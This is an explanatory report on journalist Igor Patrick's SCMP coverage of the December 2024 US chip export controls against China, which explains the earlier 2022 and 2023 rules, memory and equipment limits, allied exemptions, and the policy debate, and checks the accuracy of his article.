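# Igor Patrick's reporting on US semiconductor export controls against China, 2022–2024

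## Who is Igor Patrick, and which chip rules did he report on?

Igor Patrick is a Brazilian journalist who specialises in China. He now covers Latin America for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper based in Hong Kong. He worked for the paper in Washington during the later part of Joe Biden's presidency, when the administration was tightening its export controls on semiconductors. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The chip controls were meant to stop China from buying the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and from getting the tools to make its own.

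The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022 and made two large revisions, in October 2023 and December 2024. Patrick has one known article about them, *Biden takes a last aim at China's hi-tech ambitions*, written with Xie and published by the SCMP on 2 December 2024, the day the second revision came out. He has no known articles on the two earlier rounds, but they need explaining because the December 2024 rules extended the existing controls and closed gaps in them.

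### A China specialist in Washington

Patrick first went to Beijing in 2014, on an exchange programme, while studying journalism at PUC Minas, a university in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Porto's *A Brazilian bird's-eye view* (2023), a profile in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, traces his career to that trip. He disliked how little of the daily life he saw there was conveyed by the world's media. He returned in 2019 for a master's degree in China studies at Peking University, and in 2021 he enrolled in a second master's, in global affairs, at Tsinghua University.

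Patrick has also written about Chinese affairs since 2020 for Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's largest newspapers, according to *Igor Patrick*, a short biography from the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank. His weekly newsletter for Folha is called China, the Middle Kingdom. He co-founded Observa China, a group of young professionals and students who want a better-informed debate about China in Portuguese. In late 2023 the group ran a free course for 20 Brazilian journalists on how to cover China.

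Patrick complained to Porto that Brazil has few correspondents in China, so its media reproduce stories from The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and the Financial Times, "which all have their own agendas regarding China" and different priorities from those of the Global South. One article is not much evidence for judging whether this view influenced how he wrote about chips.

His research is about Chinese state media, not export controls. The Wilson Center's *Igor Patrick* describes the project he carried out at the Washington research institute. Other scholars had mostly studied the expansion of big outlets such as Xinhua and CGTN. Patrick looked at less visible methods in Latin America, such as Chinese influencers who work in local languages, advertising deals with online content creators, and the purchase of local media.

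Patrick's later book, *Hearts & Minds, Votes & Contracts*, draws on four years of work in China and Latin America and has case studies on Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. According to the Wilson Center's *China's Voice in Latin American Media*, one of the book's findings is that Chinese actors hide the identities of state journalists who produce social media content for Latin American audiences.

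In the spring of 2024, AFPC-USA, an association of foreign correspondents in the United States, interviewed Patrick and introduced him as a journalist who covers China and what it means for Latin America. That same spring, Colville (2024) interviewed him about Chinese influence in the region for the China Media Project, in *Hearts and Minds*. He probably covered semiconductors as part of his general beat as a Washington correspondent, rather than as a specialty.

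### When he joined the SCMP, and what carries his name

The date Patrick joined the SCMP limits which rules he could have covered as its correspondent. The earliest firm date for his work there is 25 December 2023, when Porto's profile described him as already working for the paper in Washington.

Wikipedia's draft article *Igor Patrick* gives an earlier date, saying he joined the SCMP in 2023, during or after a Wilson Center fellowship that ran from 2022 to 2023. If that is right, he was not yet at the SCMP when the October 2022 rules appeared, and he may or may not have been there by October 2023. A volunteer reviewer declined the draft in February 2025 because its references did not show enough independent coverage of him. It is weak evidence for the year, but nothing contradicts it.

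His biographies do not say when he left Washington. The December 2024 chip article has a Washington dateline, and the Inter-American Dialogue now lists him as the paper's Latin America correspondent, based in Rio de Janeiro, so he moved after the article.

Three SCMP articles with his byline are confirmed, and only one is about chips:

| Date | Co-author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | Kawala Xie | New US controls on chipmaking equipment, software and memory |
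| 6 May 2025 | Zhao Ziwen | A congressional hearing on suspected Chinese surveillance sites in Cuba |
| 2 December 2025 | Khushboo Razdan | The Trump administration's claims about a Chinese ban on some Brazilian soybeans |

The two stories from 2025 appear in *Joe Biden's China policy*, a running feed of the South China Morning Post's stories. Patrick shares the byline on all three stories, so readers cannot tell which sentences he wrote. "Patrick reported" here means "Patrick and a colleague reported".

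Patrick's colleagues Ann Cao and Shi Jiangtao covered the earlier rules. Cao wrote from Shanghai about one part of the October 2022 package, and Shi reported on the October 2023 rules.

This account of Patrick's chip reporting relies on the opening paragraphs of one article, without a full list of his work for the SCMP or Folha to check it against. He may well have written more about chips.

### How the controls work

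The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote all three rounds of rules and enforces them. In a law journal article on the chip controls, Steinfeld (2025) sorts the ones that affect China into three broad categories: controls on products because of their technical characteristics, controls on sales to particular buyers, and controls on sales for military uses and to military users.

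A control on a product applies to any buyer in China, whether a university or an arms maker, while a control on a buyer can block shipments of ordinary goods that other companies there can buy freely.

BIS controls buyers mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive specified goods only under licence. In December 2021, for example, it added 34 Chinese entities, including the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes. Sellers can still apply for a licence, so a listing is not automatically a total ban, but BIS often has a policy of refusing.

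US export controls would do little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, since much of the world's chip production happens in Taiwan and South Korea. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US licence requirements to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with American software and orders it from a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines. BIS can require a licence before the factory ships the chip to China, even though the chip never enters the United States.

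The reach of that rule depends on how many chips rely on an American input at some stage of production. All of the most advanced ones do, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a scholarly account of the October 2022 rules. China also had no domestic substitutes of equal quality. The policy would have been much weaker if either condition had not held, because buyers could have ignored it if they had a supplier that used no American inputs or a good domestic one.

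### October 2022: chips, supercomputers, machines and people

The controls on AI chips, which are processors powerful enough to train or run large AI models, began before there was a public rule. In August 2022 US officials told Nvidia, the leading American designer of these chips, to stop selling its A100 and H100 to customers in China. New licence requirements also blocked Nvidia's competitor AMD from exporting its MI250. BIS did not officially announce these restrictions.

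The October 2022 rules turned this into general law, and went a good deal further. They had four main parts.

- **AI chips.** Exporters needed a licence to send China chips above set technical thresholds, whoever had designed them. This replaced instructions to individual companies with a test that any company could apply to its own products.
- **Supercomputers.** The rules also looked at where a chip was going. A less powerful processor could need a licence if the exporter knew that the buyer meant it for a supercomputer in China.
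- **Chipmaking equipment.** This means the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect chips during manufacture. The rules restricted the machines and their components, along with software for designing chips.
- **Work by "US persons".** American citizens and residents, among others, could no longer freely support the development or production of certain chips in China.

Engineers label each generation of chip manufacturing by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same space. The equipment controls used these labels, and BIS set the threshold for processors at 14 or 16 nanometres. A Chinese factory could still make older kinds of chip, such as those used in cars and washing machines, but was not supposed to get American help in making advanced ones.

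The limits on people are the oddest of the four because they can apply even when no goods cross a border, such as when an engineer brings only experience to a Chinese factory. Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several top executives at the affected companies had worked in the American semiconductor industry and become US citizens before returning to China. The rules left them in a precarious position because their citizenship suddenly conflicted with their jobs.

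BIS restricted equipment, software and expertise as well as finished chips, to keep Chinese manufacturers from using American technology to make the chips China could no longer buy. China had been trying to build its own semiconductor industry for years. In 2014 its government set the goal of a world-leading position in every part of the supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A ban on chips alone would have given Chinese manufacturers a captive market and left them free to buy American machines to supply it.

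### October 2023: why the A800 passed one test and failed the next

The weak point of the October 2022 rules was their technical test for AI chips. The rules covered a chip only if it met two conditions, one for computing power (how much arithmetic it can do per second) and one for interconnect bandwidth (how fast it can exchange data with other chips).

The second condition made sense because a large AI model is too big to train on one processor. Developers divide the work among thousands of processors, which have to keep passing intermediate results to one another. If the links are slow, the processors spend part of their time waiting, so a chip that is fast by itself but slow to communicate is less useful in a large cluster.

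Nvidia responded with a chip for the Chinese market, the A800, which had the computing power of the A100 but a slower link to other chips. Write P for a chip's computing power and B for its interconnect bandwidth, and let P* and B* be the thresholds that BIS had set. The October 2022 test was then:

*licence required if P ≥ P\* and B ≥ B\**

The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia could not sell it to China without a licence. The A800 had the same computing power (P), so it met the first condition, but its data transfer rate (B) was below the threshold B*. The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without reducing its computing power.

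When a rule applies only to chips that meet two conditions, a designer can avoid it by falling short on just one, and will choose the one that matters less to customers. Here that was the speed of the link between chips. A slower link made no difference to work on a single chip, and buyers could accept the handicap for work on many chips.

*Where the Chips Fall*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, faults BIS for treating the link as a chokepoint at all. Manufacturers could understate a chip's interconnect speed, or sell it with a "configurable" speed that the customer adjusted after purchase. Those tricks differ from the A800, whose link really was slower, but they exploit the same condition. CSIS also argues that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Training a model this way is wasteful,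 but it works for a developer who has the money and cannot buy better chips.

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 16 November. It covered AI chips, chipmaking equipment and new additions to the Entity List. For the A800 the change that mattered was a deletion: the new rule removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, as Yang and Shah (2023) explain in *U.S. Further Tightens Export Controls and Further Restricts China's Access*. For a chip with the A100's computing power, the test now came down to:

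*licence required if P ≥ P\**

The A800's computing power had always been above the threshold, so the chip now needed a licence regardless of any changes to its link. To avoid the control, a designer would have to reduce the computing power, which is what the customer is paying for.

Fortune (2023) reported that the revision was meant to capture the chips Nvidia had made for China, and that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised to control any further redesign that enabled AI work "the very next day". The revision itself came a full year after the first rule.

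By then the equipment controls had also shown a weakness. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC, well past the controls' 14/16-nanometre threshold. CSIS regards the phone as the most dramatic evidence that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds. Nvidia's A800 had complied with the letter of a badly drawn test, and a better test fixed that problem, but redefining "AI chip" would not fix the failure of the equipment controls to stop SMIC from making an advanced chip.

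The Bureau of Industry and Security has since relaxed its position on some processors. It now considers applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, if the exporter meets certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

After October 2023, the rules still did not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers so that it can supply data to a processor very quickly. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so a Chinese company that designed its own AI chip would still need HBM, and could still buy it abroad. BIS put controls on HBM in December 2024, in the package that Patrick and Xie covered.

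## What did his December 2024 article say, and does it match the rule?

Patrick and Xie described most of the December 2024 package correctly. Their numbers for equipment and software and their account of the memory controls match the government's. They were less accurate about the foreign direct product rule. They called it a power to "inspect" foreign goods, but it requires sellers to get a licence. They also gave the impression that one of its new provisions applied to every company on the Entity List, when it applied to 16.

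These claims all come from the article's opening paragraphs. The package had two parts, a long rule on goods and technology and a shorter one that changed the Entity List. Both took effect on 2 December, but sellers had until the end of the month to comply with most of the new requirements.

The headline called the package Biden's "last aim" at China's technology. In a briefing from the same week, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), the consultancy The Asia Group also expected no further update before the change of president. Both were slightly premature, because the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in January 2025 that amended and clarified the December one.

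### Equipment and software

Patrick and Xie reported restrictions on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three categories of software. Both figures appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The legal text sorts goods by classification number instead. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the law firm Covington counted eight new and eight revised entries, covering memory as well as equipment. The figure of 24 is therefore the agency's own tally, and the reporters probably took it from the press release.

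The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chipmaking tools at two levels, which a single total doesn't show. Sellers need a licence to send anyone in China a tool that is useful only for advanced chips, but if a factory could also use the tool for older chips, they need one only for certain buyers or uses. The full rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), moved seven kinds of tool from the stricter level to the looser one because manufacturers of older chips already used them. The package therefore relaxed a few nationwide controls while adding many others.

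Some of the new controls targeted the process SMIC had used to make Huawei's 7-nanometre phone processor. SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, so it used older ones and built up each fine pattern in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Each pass has to line up almost exactly with the one before, so BIS restricted equipment that measures and corrects the alignment. It also restricted software that adjusts a pattern in advance so that an older machine can print finer features.

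BIS also controlled the tools for making HBM. Manufacturers connect the layers of an HBM stack with vertical wires, which run through deep, narrow holes in the silicon. BIS restricted machines that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, if they also work fast and evenly enough for mass production. It believed this would cover the machines used for advanced packaging without affecting older processes.

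Patrick and Xie called the software "essential for semiconductor development", which is too broad because a company can develop many older chips without it.

### How the memory limit works

The article's main point about HBM, that BIS restricted both US-origin and foreign-made memory, is accurate. The restriction on foreign-made memory matters most because two of the three companies that dominate the market, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* identifies Samsung as Huawei's most important supplier, so a limit on American memory alone would have left Huawei free to keep buying from Samsung.

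BIS could already control South Korean memory under an existing provision for advanced computing goods, because Samsung and SK Hynix make their chips with American machines. It did not need either of its new foreign direct product provisions to do so.

The body of the article describes the new limit correctly, but the line under the headline is less accurate. It refers to "products using high-bandwidth memory technologies", but the limit applies to memory sold by itself. Once a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor, the finished product comes under the separate thresholds for AI chips. For example, Nvidia could still sell the H20, a weaker processor for the Chinese market, even though it contains a type of HBM that Samsung could no longer sell to Huawei. Editors often write the lines under headlines, so the error may not be Patrick's.

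The limit depends on a quantity that BIS calls memory bandwidth density. This is the amount of data a stack can move each second, divided by the area the stack takes up:

*density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres)*

A seller needs a licence to export an HBM stack to China if the stack's bandwidth density is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 100 square millimetres, for example, would have a density of 8. Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit.

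BIS divided bandwidth by area so that manufacturers could not get round the limit by splitting up the memory. Under a cap on bandwidth alone, a manufacturer could have replaced the imaginary stack with four smaller ones, each moving 200 gigabytes per second and covering 25 square millimetres. Each would have a quarter of the bandwidth but the same density of 8. This measure is harder to avoid than the October 2022 test for AI chips, which Nvidia avoided by changing one number that mattered less to customers.

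The nationwide control begins at a density of 2, but memory with a density below 3.3 can qualify for an exception that lets a company ship it without applying for a licence. CSIS treats 3.3 as the point where the control begins, which is not quite right. To use the exception, the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the finished product, deliver directly to the site that will package it, and avoid distributors. The finished product must also stay below the thresholds for AI chips. If more than 1% of the memory goes missing at some packaging sites, the exporter has to explain the gap or report it within 60 days.

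The two readings have much the same effect in practice. Companies can still export HBM2, introduced in 2016, to China for uses other than AI chips, but they generally cannot export newer generations. BIS normally refuses licences to Chinese companies but approves them for foreign companies with operations in China.

Patrick and Xie wrote of exports "to China", but the control also applies to Chinese companies abroad. Huawei cannot legally avoid it by buying the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

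### A licence requirement, not an inspection

The article's clearest mistake is its explanation of the foreign direct product rule. Patrick and Xie write that the rule lets Washington "inspect products manufactured outside its borders if they contain American technology". *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, explains that the rule only extends export controls to certain foreign-made goods. It gives US officials no right to inspect anything.

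The rule puts the burden on the seller, who must work out whether it applies, apply for a licence if it does, and could face penalties for getting it wrong. Taken literally, the word "inspect" wrongly suggests that American officials check crates in foreign ports.

The phrase "contain American technology" is also misleading. A foreign machine can come under the foreign direct product rule without containing any American parts, if American technology helped to make it. US law has a separate test for American content, the de minimis rule, which usually brings a foreign product under US controls when American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In December BIS lowered that threshold to zero for the chipmaking machines it was targeting, if they contained an American chip. The article's wording fits the de minimis rule better than the foreign direct product rule.

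Patrick and Xie were right that BIS had made two changes to the foreign direct product rule. Both bring more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under US control, but they have different triggers, as the rule and the law firm analysis Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) set out:

| | Equipment provision | Footnote 5 provision |
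|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The seller knows the machine is going to China, Macau or another country in the same restricted group | The seller knows that a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is involved in the deal, or that the machine will go into something it makes, buys or orders |
| Buyers | Anyone in those places | 16 entities |
| Machines | Mostly tools specific to advanced chips | A longer list, including many tools that also make older chips |

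"Knows" here includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller cannot escape the rule by not asking where a machine is going.

The article said the equipment provision covers equipment bound for mainland China or Macau. That is correct but incomplete, because the restricted destinations also include countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The bigger change was the test for whether a foreign machine was connected enough to the United States. A South Korean company might build a machine for depositing thin films on silicon, using its own designs and no American parts. If the machine has a control chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment, that one chip is enough under the December rule to bring the whole machine under US control.

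BIS went further and presumed that any chip in the world had passed through at least one relevant American tool. If a machine is on either provision's list and contains a chip, its seller must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. CSIS points out that this could conceivably cover all chipmaking equipment made anywhere, including a Chinese machine with only Chinese chips. The rule was meant for American and allied companies, which have much to lose from breaking US law. Washington did not expect Chinese companies in China to obey it.

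It also ended a profitable arrangement. Over the previous five years, American toolmakers had moved much more of their production abroad, partly to keep selling to China without technically breaking the controls. A machine built in Malaysia might have had too little American content to be covered under the old tests, but it would almost certainly contain a chip.

### Which listed companies the rule reached

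Patrick and Xie wrote that the other provision restricts the foreign-made goods that can go "to companies on the Commerce Department's entity list", which suggests that it covers every company on the list. The Entity List document, also from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), applied it to nine newly listed entities and seven already on the list. The press release, which was the article's likely source, had limited the provision to companies with the Footnote 5 mark, but the article left out this important qualification. "Goods" is also too broad, because the provision covers only chipmaking equipment and its parts.

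One of the 16 was the memory manufacturer XMC, which CSIS describes as Huawei's main partner for making HBM.

BIS added 140 entities to the list, 131 of them without the Footnote 5 mark. The list's ordinary licence requirement still applied to those 131, with a presumption of denial for most of them. A caption in the article described the list as Chinese companies that American toolmakers "cannot supply", which overstates the legal restriction but is close to its practical effect. Most of the added entities were Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries, along with some chip factories and investment companies. A few were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

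In theory, the earlier rules made many of these listings unnecessary. Since October 2022, American companies had needed a licence for almost anything they knew would help to make advanced chips in China. But it was hard to prove what they knew. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others bought American tools through shell companies and partners, and the research firm SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of ordering equipment for 28-nanometre chips and using it for 7-nanometre ones. Listing a company by name removes the need to prove what the seller knew, because the seller needs a licence no matter what the buyer promises to do with the machine.

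The listings also had gaps. BIS let XMC use a new exception to keep buying some equipment for older chips, if the seller notified the agency 45 days ahead and confirmed every year that the factory was not making advanced chips. CSIS doubts that this would stop XMC from buying tools for older chips and later using them to make HBM. BIS also did not list CXMT, the strongest Chinese producer of standard computer memory and a likely future maker of advanced HBM. According to one unconfirmed trade press report, Japan had argued forcefully against listing it. Japanese toolmakers had good reason to oppose a listing, because CXMT was expanding quickly and buying a lot of foreign equipment.

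### Why Japan and the Netherlands were exempt and South Korea was not

American controls on equipment depend on Japan and the Netherlands because their companies make machines that Chinese factories could buy instead. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron sells many of the other tools a factory needs. Both governments introduced their own controls in 2023, after reaching an understanding with Washington. In July, Japan added advanced lithography machines and other equipment to its control list for exports to all regions. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines.

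These measures were narrower than the American ones. They mainly restricted listed types of machine, while the United States also restricted certain buyers, certain uses and the work of its own citizens. By December 2024 the allies still had no comparable limits on selling components to Chinese equipment makers, which could use them to build substitutes for the machines China could no longer import. The allies also had fewer officials to investigate how a buyer would use a tool. CSIS thinks the long list of named companies was partly meant to help them, since checking whether a buyer is on a list is much easier than investigating what its factory does.

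The December rule exempted 33 countries from the new equipment provision, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union. A Dutch company could ship a machine from the Netherlands under Dutch law without an American licence, but it would need one to ship the same machine from a factory in Malaysia, which was not on the list. This gave foreign companies a reason to keep production at home, and ASML had threatened earlier that year to move out of the Netherlands.

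South Korea was missing from the list, as were Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. BIS said it exempted the listed countries because their governments belonged to international export control groups and had the legal power to control the equipment. That cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea also belongs to the main such group, the Wassenaar Arrangement. CSIS gives a better explanation, which is that South Korea had not adopted controls equivalent to the American ones. Officials told CSIS that the exemption was an incentive for South Korea to join the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

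The exemption for listed countries covered only equipment, so the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix would have needed licences to sell advanced HBM to China even if South Korea had been on the list. Its absence hurt South Korean toolmakers such as SEMES, which now came under the American rule even when they shipped from South Korea.

South Korea could still escape the equipment provision without being on the list, because the rule also exempts exports from any country that controls the same items and applies the same licensing policy. CSIS suggests that the South Korean government might prefer not to adopt its own controls. China could blame and punish South Korea if it did. Without them, South Korean companies would face much the same restrictions, but the United States would be the one imposing them.

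## How did officials and industry argue about AI, and how much of that did he report?

Patrick and Xie reported the Biden administration's main public argument about AI, writing that the limits on HBM were meant to keep Beijing from expanding the military uses of its AI. Officials also wanted to keep a general lead in AI and slow the growth of China's chip industry. The article's opening paragraphs cover the chip industry but not the general lead. They include no quotes from chip companies, members of Congress or Chinese officials, though news stories often leave reactions until later.

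### Three aims

In its December 2024 press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that powerful AI models could speed up battlefield decisions and make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said they could also help a government track minorities and dissidents by face and voice. Raimondo had made the military argument more bluntly in Manila that March. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that China could not have America's most sophisticated technology "for their military advancement".

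Officials justified also applying the controls to sales to ordinary Chinese companies by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Thea Rozman Kendler, then a senior BIS official, said the policy created a significant risk that advanced chips would end up in military use, whoever bought them.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in September 2022, three weeks before the first rules. In a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, he rejected the old "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He gave military reasons but also cited scientific discovery and economic growth, so his argument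 did not depend on the Chinese army using AI. Raimondo repeated the goal in a speech at MIT that November (Ambrose 2022, *Raimondo Spells Out Biden's Strategy for Competing with China*).

The administration was also open about wanting to slow China's chip industry. In December 2024 BIS said one of its two primary objectives was to impair China's development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The October 2022 rules had gone further and, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, were an attempt to push Chinese factories back to older technology by cutting off even spare parts and maintenance.

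Secretary of State Antony Blinken nevertheless denied in April 2024 that the United States was "containing or holding back China". In an interview covered in Reuters' *US chip bans not meant to hobble China's growth, Blinken says* (2024), he cited a new Huawei laptop with an Intel processor as evidence. It was a poor example because the Trump administration had granted Intel's licence to supply Huawei, and Republicans were already attacking Biden for leaving it in place. The following month the United States stopped Intel and Qualcomm from supplying such chips to Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *Amid China tech advances, US national security is 'foremost'*.

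Blinken was right that the controls left most trade alone. Raimondo pointed out the same month that American companies still sold China billions of dollars' worth of chips, and said she wanted to withhold only the "crown jewels" (Hammer, 2024, *US should not delink from China*). But the administration did want to hold back Chinese technology in one important field, and Blinken's denial is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's speech or with the objectives BIS announced that December.

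Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, rejects the military explanation. He told The Wire China, a news magazine, that it was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real purpose was economic competition. He argued that the Chinese army would use AI whether or not Chinese companies could buy a particular Nvidia chip. He has a point, because an army needs far fewer chips than a whole economy does, and a nationwide ban is unlikely to keep out every small shipment. But the army could also use models trained by civilian companies, and those companies need very large numbers of chips. A nationwide ban could limit those models even if the army got all the chips it wanted for itself.

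### What Patrick and Xie conveyed

Patrick and Xie wrote in their first sentence that the rules would curb China's ability to develop chips critical to "military technologies, artificial intelligence and hi-tech weaponry". Readers would have understood that Washington wanted to slow China's chip industry mainly to weaken its military, but BIS listed slowing the industry as a separate objective.

The opening text doesn't mention Sullivan's aim of a general lead. The headline, which refers to China's "hi-tech ambitions", comes closer, as does the title of an embedded video, which gives Biden's goal as "a 10 year handicap". Editors probably chose both. It was reasonable to report the government's stated reason on the day of the announcement, but a line from Sullivan's speech would have shown readers that the policy was about more than weapons.

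No confirmed byline connects Patrick to the SCMP's story about Intel and Qualcomm, which covers Raimondo's testimony to a House committee. He was in Washington at the time and may have written it. The same is true of the paper's story on a speech she gave in December 2023, *US commerce chief warns against China 'threat'*.

### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Chip companies objected first that the controls cost them money, and Raimondo did not dispute it. In a December 2023 speech to an audience that included chip executives, she said some of them had been "a little cranky" with her about lost revenue. "Such is life," she said, adding that national security mattered more, according to Martin (2023), in *'We cannot let China get these chips'*.

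The losses are hard to see in Nvidia's accounts. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster. The controls probably reduced Nvidia's growth, but these figures don't show by how much.

The three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, complained that they were losing ground to foreign rivals. Washington responded by pressing Japan and the Netherlands to adopt controls of their own. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* still cites "major collateral damage" to American toolmakers. But a person familiar with their lobbying told The Wire China that the companies had persuaded officials to keep the rules narrow, and so kept doing "a ton of business in China".

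Nvidia's more serious objection was that the controls helped its Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, and Huawei can use the money to make better ones. Nvidia told The Wire China that Biden's controls had "enriched Huawei" and brought no benefit.

Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS, replies that the controls also stop Huawei from making good chips. "Huawei chips are lousy," he says in Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*. The first Trump administration had already blocked Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, from making advanced chips for Huawei, and Huawei gains less from a captive market if it can't get good chips made.

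China was also looking for substitutes long before October 2022. CSIS says self-sufficiency in chips became a top national security priority for Beijing after 2018, with more than $100 billion in state support. By May 2021, the memory manufacturer YMTC had reportedly kept more than 800 people working full time for two years to replace its American suppliers. Selling China more Nvidia chips in 2022 would probably not have ended this effort, although it would have left Huawei with fewer customers.

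Michael Horowitz, who worked on chip policy in Biden's Defense Department, told The Wire China that the more American chips are sold around the world, the more likely some are to reach China illegally. But tighter limits, he said, leave more of the market open to Chinese companies.

### Congress and the gaps for Huawei

The loudest complaint in Congress was that the rules were too weak. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Raimondo two days after the December 2024 announcement. Bloomberg reported that he praised the limits on HBM but objected to how BIS treated Huawei's suppliers.

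Moolenaar's main example was SMIC. The rules effectively blocked all shipments to its Beijing facility but allowed officials to approve some items for Shanghai case by case. Among three chipmakers with links to Huawei, BIS would normally refuse licences for Qingdao Si'En but would consider some applications for SwaySure and Shenzhen Pensun individually. Moolenaar saw "no national security justification" for this, and he also asked why BIS had left the memory company CXMT off the Entity List.

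The Commerce Department promised only to respond "through the appropriate channels". Its defence would probably have resembled Kendler's statement on the day of the announcement, which said that BIS wanted to restrict the most advanced technology "without unduly interfering" with other trade.

Advanced and older chip production are hard to separate inside a factory. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move between 14-nanometre and more advanced production. CSIS also describes two SMIC factories, one for advanced chips and one for older ones, that were in effect a single factory because an overhead track carried wafers between them. The December rules included a warning to exporters to watch for such connections, but the example supports Moolenaar's view that it is risky to treat parts of one company differently.

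Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was satisfied with the package. He had joined Moolenaar earlier that year in urging BIS to act against some of the companies it now listed, so their disagreement was about how far to go.

### Beijing's response

Chinese officials condemned the controls from the start. McDonald (2023) reported in *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* that they asked Raimondo to loosen the controls when she visited Beijing in August 2023, and that she refused. Chinese officials argued, among other things, that Washington used export controls for economic leverage and that security was an excuse. The Biden administration consistently denied this.

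In December 2024 China answered with export controls of its own. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists the measures: a ban in principle on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, stricter reviews of graphite exports, and a ban on sending goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. China had already restricted gallium and germanium after earlier rounds of US controls, but the new measures specifically targeted the United States.

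Four Chinese industry associations also urged companies to be careful about buying American chips, which they called unreliable and insecure. The Asia Group saw this as an attempt to start a nationalist boycott. A boycott could also help Chinese chipmakers, because companies would need their products instead.

Beijing has since suspended the mineral ban as part of a trade truce. The suspension began in November 2025 for one year and has been extended to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). The ban on supplying American military users is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

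### What Huawei's phone can and cannot show

Chinese state media said Huawei's 2023 phone, which used a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, proved that American sanctions had failed. According to Fortune (2024), Raimondo said the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States" and took the gap as a sign that the controls were working.

China was behind before the controls existed, so a gap alone does not prove that they worked. Progress does not prove that they failed either, because China could have made progress even if the controls had slowed it down.

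The timing makes the phone a poor test of Biden's rules in particular. SMIC had been working on this manufacturing process since at least early 2020, and by July 2022 it was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining. It had bought much of its equipment under weaker controls. From December 2020 BIS normally refused SMIC only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and few machines met that description. The Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

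The phone does show that the October 2022 rules had not pushed SMIC back to older technology. SMIC's manufacturing improved in the year after the rules came out. YMTC, however, had to abandon plans for an advanced storage chip, at least temporarily.

It does not show that China could make such chips without American technology. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7-nanometre factory needs. CSIS also thinks Huawei probably designed the chip with pirated American software.

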